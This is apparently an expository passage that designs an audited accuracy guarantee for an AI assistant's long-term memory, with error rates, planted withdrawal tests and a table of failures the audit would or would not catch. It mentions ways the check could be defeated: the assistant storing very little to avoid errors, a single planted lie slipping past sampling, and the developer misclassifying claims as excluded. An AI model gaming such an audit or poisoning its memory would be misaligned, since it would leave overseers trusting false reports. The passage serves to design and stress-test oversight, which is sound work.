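The developer originally promised that in at least 95 weeks out of 100, at most 2 percent of the claims stored that week would be false. At GPT-5.4's rates, the assistant stores about 654 claims a week, so the limit is 13 false ones. If each claim has exactly a 2 percent chance of being false, the count exceeds 13 in more than four weeks out of ten. To keep the original promise, the average error rate would have to be about 1.3 percent. The version below therefore limits the error rate instead of the weekly count, and adds what the original left out. It treats all 1,000 weekly claims as the kinds it covers.

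| Part | The assistant's guarantee |
|---|---|
| Property | A newly stored claim has at most a 2 percent chance of being false on that day. The assistant stores at least 75 percent of the true claims it meets. Within 48 hours of a withdrawal by the source, or of a confirmed report of an error, it stops using the claim and everything recorded as derived from it. |
| Claims covered | Claims about places, businesses, products and public events that an auditor can check independently. Private conversations, motives, predictions and medical claims are excluded, and the assistant may store them only as reports of what a named source said. |
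| Assumptions | At most one incoming claim in five is false. The verifier errs no more often than it did in tests. The auditors are usually right and don't use the assistant's sources. |
| Strength | Probabilistic for the two rates, which concern claims as a group. The 48-hour limit holds in every case. |
| Sign of a breach | The betting test on 100 randomly chosen new claims a week reaches its alarm level, a monthly sample shows that the assistant stores too few true claims, or a planted claim is still in use after 48 hours. Any of these stops the assistant from storing new claims until an outside reviewer has found the cause. |

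If the error rate rises to 5 percent just as one of the monthly bets begins, the alarm typically comes after three and a half weeks of audits. By then about 110 false claims will have entered the memory, and the audit will have identified only about 17 of them. When learning stops, the assistant should therefore also mark everything it stored in that period as unverified. If each check takes ten minutes, the audit requires about 17 hours of work a week.

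The auditors need a separate sample to measure the true acceptance rate, because rejected claims never reach the memory. Suppose they check 200 incoming claims a month and find that 160 are true. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5 percent over twelve monthly tests, they should object only if the assistant stored 104 or fewer of the 160. This test is weak. If the rate fell from 75 to 65 percent, the test would detect the fall only about half the time in any one month. The 48-hour limit is easier to test. If the auditors plant and withdraw 20 claims a month and the assistant handles all 240 correctly in a year, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails in at most 1.2 percent of cases like these.

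Bloomfield and Rushby would call it a safe failure when learning stops, because the assistant can still look things up without storing them. The developer should rehearse this by triggering a false alarm and checking that learning stops. But if learning stops for long, the assistant's memory goes out of date.

| Failure | Would the guarantee reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The verifier gets worse on many subjects | Yes, usually within weeks |
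| The assistant avoids errors by storing very little | Yes, if the drop is large |
| Ten websites copy one wrong listing | Yes for such listings as a group, if the auditors phone or visit the shops |
| The auditors consult the same directory as the assistant | No, the audit would look excellent |
| The withdrawal program runs but has no effect | Yes, through the planted claims |
| A false claim survives in an unrecorded copy | Only if the auditors plant copies as well |
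| A true claim becomes false after the assistant stores it | Only if a source withdraws it or somebody reports it |
| Somebody plants one lie about one person | Probably not |
| A falsehood belongs to an excluded kind of claim | No |
| The model learned a falsehood before release | No, because it isn't a stored claim |

The single planted lie may do the most harm, for example if it accuses a shopkeeper of fraud. The weekly audit checks 100 of about 654 new claims, so it has a 15 percent chance of including the lie. Even if the auditors find it, it counts as one error among many and is unlikely to set off the alarm. The developer could have every accusation against a named person checked before the assistant stores it, which would work as long as such claims are rare.

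The exclusions also give the developer a way to cheat. After an embarrassing error about a shop's closure, the developer might argue that the claim was a prediction and therefore excluded. To prevent this, the assistant should classify each claim before storing it, and the auditors should check a sample of those classifications. The developer should also publish the share of claims excluded each month. If that share rose from 10 to 60 percent, the developer could meet the guarantee while it covered only 40 percent of the claims the assistant stores.
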